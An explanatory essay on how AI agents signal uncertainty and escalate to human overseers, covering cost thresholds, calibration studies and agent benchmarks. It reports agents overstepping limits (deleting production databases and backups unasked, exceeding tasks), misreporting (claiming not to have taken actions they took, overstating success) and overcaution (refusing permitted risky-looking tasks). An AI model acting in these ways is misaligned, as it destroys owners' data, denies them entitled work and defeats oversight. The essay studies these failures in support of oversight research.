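# Should AI agents signal uncertainty and call for human help in standard ways?

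## What an escalation signal is and what could be standardised

An AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money, and ordinary programs carry them out. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines it similarly, as a language model combined with non-AI components that call and execute external tools. An agent works alone most of the time, but sometimes it needs a person's input and has to signal this with a question, a warning, a percentage or a window with an "Approve" button. Products do this differently, which raises the question of whether people would oversee agents better if the signals were the same across products.

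Suppose an agent is repairing the database behind a small website, and the repair involves wiping a database and rebuilding it. Developers keep disposable test copies for this purpose, and the address in the agent's settings probably points to one. But it might point to the live database, which holds the customers' data. The agent can wipe the database and carry on, wipe it and report afterwards, ask the owner before touching anything, or stop and leave the job undone.

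Something close to this has happened more than once. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Futurism reported that when the owner questioned the agent, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the rehearsal copy of the system, and had not checked. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the owner could see for himself that the deletion had required no confirmation.

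In July a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the database of a personal web project, as Antipov (2026) recounts in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent passed the live database's address to a tool that expected a scratch copy, and the tool reset all 22 tables. The agent then told the developer, in the words quoted in the Russian title, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The report was honest and probably helped with the repair, but it came after the reset, when the owner had nothing left to decide.

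An agent escalates when it hands a decision to a person instead of acting on its own judgement. A report after the deletion is therefore not an escalation, however candid. Engineers sometimes define the word more strictly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalating as suspending the agent's work until a higher authority responds, though that authority may be another agent. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) adds that every action contains an implicit decision about escalation, so an agent that sends a delete command has already chosen not to ask.

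The overseer is the person who receives an agent's signals and can approve, correct or stop it. With most agents, this is the user, who has to supervise the agent while trying to get a job done. This double role is central to the argument of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). A confidence signal is any word, number or mark by which an agent states how likely it is to be right, such as "probably the test copy" or "80%". Calibration concerns whether agents that state 80% are right 80% of the time. A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it.

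### Doubt, danger and authority

When the database agent pauses, it could mean any of three things, which people, products and models all conflate. "I may be wrong" is about the agent's knowledge, because it cannot tell which copy the address belongs to. "This action is dangerous" is about the consequences, because wiping a database that has no backup destroys the data even if the agent was sure it was right. "I am not authorised to decide this" is about what the owner has allowed the agent to decide, and it can be true even when the action is harmless and the agent has no doubts.

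Each can occur without the others. If an owner who is closing the business orders an agent to delete the live database, the action is dangerous but authorised and clear. An agent choosing between two empty test copies may be quite unsure, but neither choice would do harm. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, also separates doubt from danger, noting that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if it can be undone, while the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it cannot.

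In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) separated how risky a task looks from whether an agent is permitted to do it. They rewrote the same tasks so that some versions looked risky but were permitted and others looked routine but were forbidden, keeping the tools and workflow comparable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted tasks. Some of those failures may be due to incompetence. But in 16 of the 17 combinations of model and surrounding software, the most common failure within a matched pair was to handle the forbidden task correctly and fail the permitted one. The models seem to treat tasks that look dangerous as if they were forbidden.

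Human judges also have some trouble agreeing on what an agent should do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had three computer-science students label 156 short scenarios with one of four responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached .543 on whether the agent should act at all and .437 on which of the four responses was right. The gap between the two scores is only suggestive, because there were just three students and nearly all their labels were "act" or "ask for permission".

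Designers often combine different reasons for escalating into a single signal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. This is a sensible rule for when to pause, but an owner who sees only that the agent has paused does not know whether to look up a fact, make a backup or approve some spending.

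*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent should say what is missing each time it pauses, with a different remedy for each kind of gap. If a required detail is absent, the agent should ask for it. If it cannot confirm the state of the system, it should run one limited check and hand over to a person if the check fails. If it lacks approval for a binding or high-impact step, it should state the consequences and request approval. Separating missing instructions from unverified facts is useful because they need different remedies. However, the scheme treats danger as part of the question of authority, since high impact helps trigger the request for approval. That is defensible as policy, but it makes it harder for an agent to warn that a step the user has already authorised will, for example, destroy the only copy of a file.

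These messages do not cover everything an agent may need from a person. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also lists supplying credentials, resolving conflicts between policies and performing physical work.

### From the agent's doubt to the person's answer

Suppose the database agent does have doubts. Several things must now go right in sequence.

An agent has to decide to raise a signal, and good judgement about a described case does not guarantee that it will. Pochampally showed models a proposed action and asked what an agent should do, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of the judgements and in 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unknown.

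The next part of a signal is its wording. Before running the same command, an agent could ask "Proceed with migration?" or say "This will erase the database at this address, and I cannot tell whether it is live". The product then has to display the words, whether in a window that blocks further work or on line 400 of a scrolling log. Even when the signal is on the screen, the overseer still has to recognise it as a signal and give it attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve so many prompts that they stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem similar to alarm fatigue in hospitals.

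The response can fail even when the person is paying attention. When a task in Pochampally's study ended in a question, the experimenter answered with a fixed "yes". After simple permission questions, the agent went on to take the action in 117 of 120 cases. After questions that mixed permission with a request for information, it did so 75% of the time, and after questions about timing, it did so only a third of the time. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had asked something that "yes" does not answer, rather than because it ignored the permission.

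Last, somebody has to decide beforehand whether the agent should wait, cancel the deletion or go ahead if nobody responds. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for shared work between people and agents, provides for short questions with a deadline and a default if no answer comes. It also requires that a deliberate "I should not decide this" look different in the record from a timeout, a crash or a low-confidence answer. Otherwise the owner who returns to a stalled job cannot tell whether the agent is waiting for a decision or has broken down.

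If the decision, wording, display, attention and response in this chain each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 59% of the time. A safe fallback would handle the failures where nobody answers a signal, but not those where the agent never raises one or someone carelessly answers "yes".

### Five things a standard could fix

"Standardise the signals" can mean five things, best thought of as layers. The examples below are invented rules for the database agent.

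| Layer | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The fields of a message | Every request names the action, the target, the reason for asking and whether the action is reversible |
| Meaning | What each level stands for | "High confidence" means right at least 95 times in 100 |
| Threshold | When the agent raises the signal | The agent asks before any deletion it cannot reverse |
| Appearance | How the signal looks or sounds | Irreversible actions carry the same red symbol in every product |
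| Response | What must follow | If nobody answers within ten minutes, the database stays untouched |

An argument for standardising one of these layers does not justify standardising the others. CHAP, for example, specifies a message field for the agent's confidence but not what the number means. Shahid and colleagues state outright that they make no claim about whether the numbers are comparable between models or what any value implies for review. Two agents could both report 0.8 and comply, even if one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The shared format is still useful because programs can sort and store the messages, but an overseer who treats the two scores as equivalent is worse off than one who knows they differ.

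Thresholds are harder to standardise than formats, because the right moment to ask depends on what is at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and proposes human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. This approach is compatible with a common rule such as "always ask before an irreversible deletion", but is hard to reconcile with a single confidence level below which every agent must stop. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that models differ in how readily they escalate at the same level of accuracy. Identical instructions may therefore produce different behaviour.

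The layers also act on different parts of the chain. Thresholds govern whether an agent signals, format and meaning shape the wording, appearance helps with display and recognition, and response rules cover the answer and the fallback. None of them directly ensures that people pay attention. People recognise a familiar red symbol more quickly, but whether they keep reading the words beside it probably depends on how often those words have been worth reading, which is affected by the thresholds.

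### Hits, misses and false alarms

A signal is a hit when the agent raises it and a person was needed. A miss is when a person was needed but the agent carried on without one, as at PocketOS. A false alarm is when the agent interrupts somebody over a decision it could safely have made itself, such as wiping a copy that everyone knows is disposable. In the remaining case, the agent rightly stays silent, and agents are worth having because they can work this way.

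An agent that asks about everything never misses a case that needs a human but saves nobody any work, while one that never asks raises no false alarms but will eventually make a serious mistake, such as wiping the wrong database. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often an agent makes each kind of error, which is what the overseer most needs to know. Measured against the majority of Pochampally's annotators, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where they would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. Someone who switches from the Gemini model to Sol and still relies on the agent to ask will often not be asked when they should be.

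These counts depend on someone's judgement of when a person was needed, and judgements differ. When the user had not asked for the proposed action, every model became much less likely to take it, but most of the student annotators still favoured acting in 8 of 12 such cases.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the usual tests of agents discourage them from asking for help when they should. In one database benchmark, the grader compares only the final state of the table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked. Stopping to ask uses up an agent's turns and may add nothing to its score. If developers train and select agents on such scores, improving the wording and display of escalation signals will not help much, because agents will seldom send them.

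### Two claims to test

The case for common signals rests on two claims. The first is that when each product words and displays its signals differently, people who work with several agents misread or overlook some of them, which weakens oversight. The second is that common signals would fix this.

Differences between products are well documented. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* found no general protocol for agents' requests to people. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 inside two products' control software with the same tasks and tools. It completed 28.1% of the tasks that looked risky but were permitted in one product, and 36.6% in the other. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how somebody configured the agent, not on the model it runs on. These findings are good reason to care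 about product design, but they do not yet show that differences between products cause the problems, since a bad interface can mislead people who have never used another.

Mitchell and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that oversight gets worse within a single product because of volume, speed and repetition. If that is the main cause, a common permission prompt could be just as tiring and appear in more products. A study could test the two explanations by comparing overseers who switch between products with overseers who stay with one, at the same number of prompts and the same rate of false alarms. To show that common signals help, a study would also have to find that people who switch catch more of the wrong deletions with common signals than with each product's own.

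## How an agent decides when to stop and ask

When the database agent considers asking its owner, there are two costs to compare. A question takes some of the owner's time. A mistake may cost far more, but only if the agent turns out to be wrong. Call the cost of one human review c_l, the cost of an error c_w, and the agent's chance of being right p. Asking costs c_l every time. Acting costs c_w only when the agent is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_w. Asking is therefore cheaper when

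c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the escalation threshold. If an error is as bad as four reviews, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should act, because the average loss is 0.4 reviews if it acts and one if it asks. At 60% it should ask, because the average loss from acting would be 1.6 reviews. An error on a live database with no backup might be as bad as a thousand reviews, which raises the threshold to 99.9%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold does as well on average, provided the agent's estimate of p is calibrated.

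Their rule assumes the person's answer is always correct. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for experts who make mistakes. If the expert is right with probability a, the threshold drops to a − c_l/c_w, so a reviewer who is right 95% of the time lowers it from 75% to 70%. An owner who approves requests without reading them lowers it much further, because the agent gains very little by asking.

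Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, traces the idea of stopping to ask back to research since 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. In later work, called "learning to defer", researchers train a system together with the rule for passing cases to an expert.

The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates its chance of being right. An agent that always overestimates this chance by 10 points will ask only when the true chance is below 65%, instead of 75%. Between 65% and 75% it acts when it should ask, and the expected loss is up to 1.4 reviews per decision instead of one. An agent that underestimates by 10 points wastes the owner's time by asking about cases between 75% and 85%. The same overestimate does much more harm when errors are more serious. If an error is as bad as 100 reviews, the threshold should be 99%, but the overconfident agent stops asking at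 89%, where acting is on average as bad as 11 reviews.

### The thresholds models use

Developers don't usually program such a threshold into a language model, but researchers can infer one from its behaviour. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this for eight models, two each from the Qwen, OpenAI GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks came from records of human decisions. Models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. As a check, they also used a fifth dataset of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The six models tested on it escalated between 68% and 100% of the time.

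Each test was a conversation of two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. The accuracy in the hint varied, so the researchers could measure how often a model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which it crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

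The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even for a prediction that is certain to be right. Models from the same family often had very different thresholds. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above the larger GPT-5-mini's. In the Qwen family, the larger model had the higher threshold, at 81% against 56%, so a buyer can't infer the threshold from a model's size. A straight line is a crude summary, since some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, but the gaps are probably too large to be caused by the fit.

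*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found an implicit threshold with a different method. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 factual questions from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, then asked the same questions again with the option to abstain. It abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. The change was gradual, and each 10 extra points of confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. In another model, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Shifting that activity from low to high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, which is good evidence that confidence helps cause the decision to abstain.

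To estimate how accurate models believed they were, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint that stated their accuracy. They then measured how often each model escalated and found the stated accuracy that had previously produced the same rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its accuracy was close to its actual accuracy on average (80% against 78%), but it underrated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overrated itself by up to 27 on Wikipedia comments. The method infers belief from behaviour, so a model that escalates less simply because it isn't given a number would also look overconfident.

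### What silence means

The threshold also determines what an owner can conclude when an agent doesn't ask. For example, an agent might make 1,000 decisions, with its chance of being right spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and ask whenever that chance is below its threshold and never when it is above.

With a threshold of 53%, like GPT-5-mini's, the agent escalates 6% of the decisions and gets 23.5% of the rest wrong, which leaves about 221 errors that nobody reviews. With a threshold of 91%, like GPT-5-nano's, it escalates 82% and gets 4.5% of the rest wrong, which leaves about 8 unreviewed errors.

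When an owner switches from the cautious agent to the bold one, the share of errors among unreviewed decisions rises from one in 22 to almost one in four, though both agents look the same when they don't ask for help. Real cut-offs are more gradual, as GPT-4o's was, so a cautious agent will let some shaky decisions through and a bold one will ask about some safe ones. This reduces the difference in their error rates but doesn't eliminate it.

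### Telling a model what a mistake costs

An obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad its mistakes are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should answer only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right. They counted how often the models followed that rule. The researchers also let the models reason longer before answering.

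| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the share of correct choices stayed where it was.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of error by its cost, and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. Without the hint, it was right only about 84% of the time. It still did the calculation, but with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At extreme cost ratios, the invented number led to the right choice anyway. At a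 ratio of four, where the choice depends on the number, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to use a given probability but not to estimate one, which an agent looking at an unfamiliar database address would have to do because it has no hint.

More recent tests suggest that the arithmetic is still a problem. In a test by You et al., models earned a point for each correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and could give up points to use an expert's answer instead. At the highest deduction, 1.5 points, consulting the expert left them with −0.5 at best, while a wrong answer of their own scored 0. All seven open-weight models in the main experiment still consulted the expert, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. The researchers also compared 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same deduction. For 16 of them, the lower bound of the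 confidence interval for the consultation rate was above 50%.

The expert's accuracy also had little effect on how often the seven models asked for help. When the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the request rate should have risen by 42 to 72 points, but it changed by between −4 and +6. The models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but when given the accuracies and the cost, they picked the better option only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. This suggests that the difficulty lay in combining the numbers. The researchers had switched reasoning off, so the models probably performed worse than they would in a product that uses it.

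Fine-tuning again helped, cutting the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. But the trained models also became less consistent, more often choosing differently between offers of equal value. In a separate task, You and colleagues replaced the model's decision with a simple outside rule that compared the model's measured confidence with the expected value of asking. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. It did just as well with a single accuracy figure for each model in place of a confidence score for each answer. The individual scores evidently added very little, so a rule based only on a model's track record can do better than the model's own judgement.

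### Stopping partway through a task

An agent's chance of success usually changes as it reads files, runs checks and learns more. Shaikh treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which a system decides after each step whether to continue or hand over. The handover is from a small model to a larger one, but the same reasoning applies to asking a person if the burden of interrupting them replaces the cost of running the larger model.

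After every step, the system updates its estimate of the chance that the small model will end up with a correct answer. It learns how to do this from earlier runs with known outcomes. It doesn't take the model's raw uncertainty as the probability, because a model can be confident and wrong. The simplest policy compares handing over now with finishing the job alone, and hands over when the estimate is below

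q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L.

Here q is the chance that the helper gets it right, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the cost of a wrong answer, κ is the cost of one more step, and T − t is the number of steps left. The first two terms are the cost rule for a fallible expert. The last term raises the threshold when many steps remain, because the small model would still incur the cost of those steps. In Shaikh's simulation, with q = 0.90, γ = 0.15, L = 1 and 40 steps at 0.002 each, the threshold starts at about 83% and falls to 75%.

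This policy hands over too early because it doesn't account for what the next step might reveal. A better one works backwards from the last step and includes the value of waiting. In the simulation, its thresholds stayed between 2% and 8% for almost the whole job, then jumped to 75% at the end, when there was nothing more to learn. It handed over 40% of cases instead of 68%, and the final answers were right 96.0% of the time instead of 93.4%.

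An agent that acts in the world can't always be so patient. In the simulation, a step uses a little computing time and does no harm. The database agent can safely read the settings file, but it can't undo wiping the database. Its last chance to learn comes just before its first irreversible action, which may be long before the end of the job. It therefore makes sense for the agent to investigate freely and apply the full threshold immediately before the wipe.

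Agents often act before checking whether they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after it had already appeared in a tool's output. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then told the user that they hadn't.

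Shaikh also tried the approach on 257 programming problems with two real models. The small model solved 62.3% alone and the large one 80.9%. Handing problems from the small model to the large one partway through an attempt solved about 75%, with 30% less text generated than when every attempt finished before any handover. The test used one pair of models and a fixed threshold, so the value of waiting remains untested outside the simulation.

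The simulation also showed how a badly calibrated estimate can mislead an overseer. Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases handed over fell from 47% to 37%. An overseer who saw only that the agent was asking less often might have concluded that it was improving.

An answer also loses value the longer an agent waits to ask for it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, left a piece of information out of agents' instructions and supplied it at set points during the work. On one group of tool-use tasks, agents that knew the goal from the start had an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Agents that learned it 10% of the way through had a 78% chance. The chance fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 39% at the 70% point, which was no better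 than never learning it. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed worth supplying until about halfway. The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense because almost everything an agent does depends on the goal.

The same researchers let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages were too late for a question about the goal.

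### Whether agents ask when something is missing

A threshold for asking only helps if the agent notices that it lacks something. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions, most of which can be discovered only during the work. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. These drops exaggerate the problem somewhat, because missing a single gap was enough to fail a task. But on the software tasks no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved its results, even on the kind of task it had not trained on, so the skill is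 at least partly learnable.

Newer models do ask questions, but often about something the user has already said. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases where the user wanted information, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions from all models, 53% were about something the user had already said and 24% about something the user had left out. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that phone agents asked for at most 44.3% of the information that only the user could supply.

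Success rates can hide guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which agents had picked the right item on tasks designed to need clarification. In 69, the agent chose while the request could still have meant at least two things. The agent had first received an answer to a clarifying question in only three. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian criticised this weakness in grading.

By the cost rule, agents should also ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage, but in two studies they hardly did. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode routine jobs such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They varied how clear the instructions were and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would spread. The agents were barely less likely to act when the stakes were higher.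 When they did act, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs changed the wrong thing or went further than the job required. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague and the agents ran without permission prompts, so these are not error rates for everyday use. Stakes also made little difference in the study by Liu and colleagues, whose 17 models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report.

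How often an agent asks for help also depends on its harness, the program that manages the model's tools and context. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. When instructions were incomplete, agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A threshold measured for a model in one product may therefore not hold in another.

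Models ask too much in You and colleagues' quiz and too little in these tasks, probably in part because the quiz lists asking as an option beside every question, whereas a working agent has to notice a gap and interrupt its work. Pochampally's comparison is consistent with this, since a model that often chose to ask in described cases seldom did so in real ones. Agents do sometimes ask in everyday use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. The finding doesn't show how many of those questions were necessary, or how many necessary ones Claude Code failed to ask.

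### One threshold or open thresholds

A single threshold for every agent, such as asking when it is less than 90% sure, could give worse results when the stakes vary, though behaviour this uneven makes such a standard appealing. The table shows how much worse the results could be for the 1,000 imagined decisions, combining reviews and errors into one total measured in reviews.

| Cost of one error | Agent that asks below 53% | Agent that asks below 91% | Best possible |
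|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviews | 502 | 836 | 500 (threshold 50%) |
| 4 reviews | 944 | 852 | 750 (threshold 75%) |
| 20 reviews | 4,478 | 982 | 950 (threshold 95%) |

The bold agent is nearly ideal for sorting holiday photos but would be disastrous for paying invoices. Any fixed threshold for asking would be wrong for most uses, and people whose agents kept asking about trivial matters would try to turn the questions off.

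Disclosure is a better candidate for a standard. An agent's maker would publish the agent's threshold, or the cost rule used to calculate it, and the owner could then set the cost of an error for the job at hand. Shaikh's design suits this because it keeps the estimate of success separate from the costs. When the costs change, the system can recalculate its thresholds without retraining the model.

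Disclosure would have to include both the agent's threshold and how often the decisions it didn't escalate turned out wrong. A stated threshold of 91% is really 71% if the agent overestimates its accuracy by 20 points. The figures should name the model, the harness and the kind of task, because each matters a lot. An owner also can't assume that an agent will follow a threshold just because its instructions contain one. Kumaran and colleagues told models to skip any question on which their confidence fell below a given level. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B until the level reached 80%, and they had to try 20 paraphrases to find a reliable one.

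At very high stakes, the calculation stops being useful. An owner may not know whether losing the live database would be 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a review, so the threshold could be anywhere from 99% to 99.9%. Checking that an agent can tell those two levels apart would take many hundreds of similar decisions with known outcomes. A rule that the agent must always ask before an irreversible deletion gives nearly the same result without any estimate, and software outside the model can enforce it.

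## How agents express confidence and how people read it

A rule that the database agent must always ask before an irreversible deletion doesn't specify what it should tell the owner about its doubts. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the address belongs to the test copy. The agent could write "This is probably the test copy", state "80% sure", show an amber label, or report that eight out of ten separate attempts picked the same copy. It could also ask for approval without mentioning any doubt. These signals come from different calculations, and some from none, even though they look interchangeable.

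A language model generates the word "probably" because it fits the context and resembles what training rewarded. Nothing in that process ties the word to how often such statements turn out to be true. A percentage that the model generates as text has the same weakness, though it looks like a measurement.

A developer can also get a confidence percentage from the model's internal probabilities. As a model writes, it gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities of the letters A to D for multiple-choice questions and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". They cite earlier work in which such internal probabilities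 were more accurate than the confidence models put into words. Both kinds of confidence appear on the screen as "80%", so the owner can't tell them apart.

Internal probabilities work best when the answer is short. Repairing a database may take dozens of steps, and no single token represents whether the job worked. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) instead collected confidence signals from an agent's whole run and trained a simple statistical model to combine them into one estimate. The model outperformed the methods they compared it with on eight benchmarks, but training it requires earlier runs with known outcomes.

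A coloured confidence label leaves out most of the information in the percentage it is based on. The product's maker picks the cut-off points. If green means 80% and above, 81% and 99% get the same colour, but 79% gets a different one. Errors in the percentage also carry over to the label.

Software can measure agreement between repeated samples without relying on what the model states about itself. It asks the model the same question ten times, for instance, and counts how often the most common answer appears. This exposes guesses that change between attempts, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. If somebody labelled the live database as a test copy in the settings file, all ten attempts will probably agree and be wrong. Ten attempts also cost about ten times as much as one.

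When an agent doesn't signal how confident it is, its owner has to judge from whatever else is on the screen, such as how long and fluent the explanation is.

### Stated confidence and actual success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested how well percentage estimates of success match what agents achieve. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software. For each task, an assessor running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work (seeing only the task and the existing code), at three points during it, and afterward (seeing the finished change). In one version, the researchers told the assessor to look for bugs before giving a number.

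| Model | Average estimate before | After | After looking for bugs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Every average estimate was at least 20 points too high. Across all models and methods, the estimate was 70% or more in 62% of the cases where the work failed, but below 30% in only 11% of the cases where it succeeded.

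Inflated estimates could still be useful if they were higher for good work than for bad. The researchers measured how often a success had a higher estimate than a failure, which would be 50% with guessing. Estimates made after the work scored 58% for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Estimates made beforehand scored slightly higher, at 62%, 64% and 53%, even though the assessor had less information. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but one example suggests how seeing the result might mislead an assessor. For a change to a web browser's dark mode, the assessor gave an estimate of 45% beforehand, because the work depended on knowing the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing plausible-looking code, but the code failed.

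Confidence also fell during the work, but the drop was a poor warning of failure. Claude's average confidence went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point. It fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed, so an owner who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted a lot of successful work.

Looking for bugs lowered the models' average estimates by 12 to 15 points and roughly doubled the cost of the assessment. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad work, so they were no better at ranking good work above bad. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for bad work, as an overseer would want, but this too may be chance.

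Agreement between models was also a poor guide to whether their estimates were right. Before the work began, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When the researchers told the assessors to look for problems, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right 38% of the time when they agreed.

The assessors could read the code but not test it, and an agent that can run tests may judge its work better. Newer models also solve more tasks of this kind, which would narrow the gap between confidence and success if their stated confidence stayed the same. Still, a 2025 study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, cited by Kaddour and colleagues, also found overconfidence in every model it tested on coding tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found it with three ways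 of prompting agents for their confidence, and suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it. The scores in that study were still useful for ranking cases, but those from Kaddour's coding agents barely were, so an owner can't assume that even the ranking is reliable.

### What readers think the model knows

A model's accurate internal estimate of whether its answer is right doesn't help an owner who never sees it. Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) measured how much of this information fails to reach people. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal probability. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

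In the study, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations. The participants scored 59% to 60% on the same pairing score, where guessing gets 50%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants' main error was trusting the models too much.

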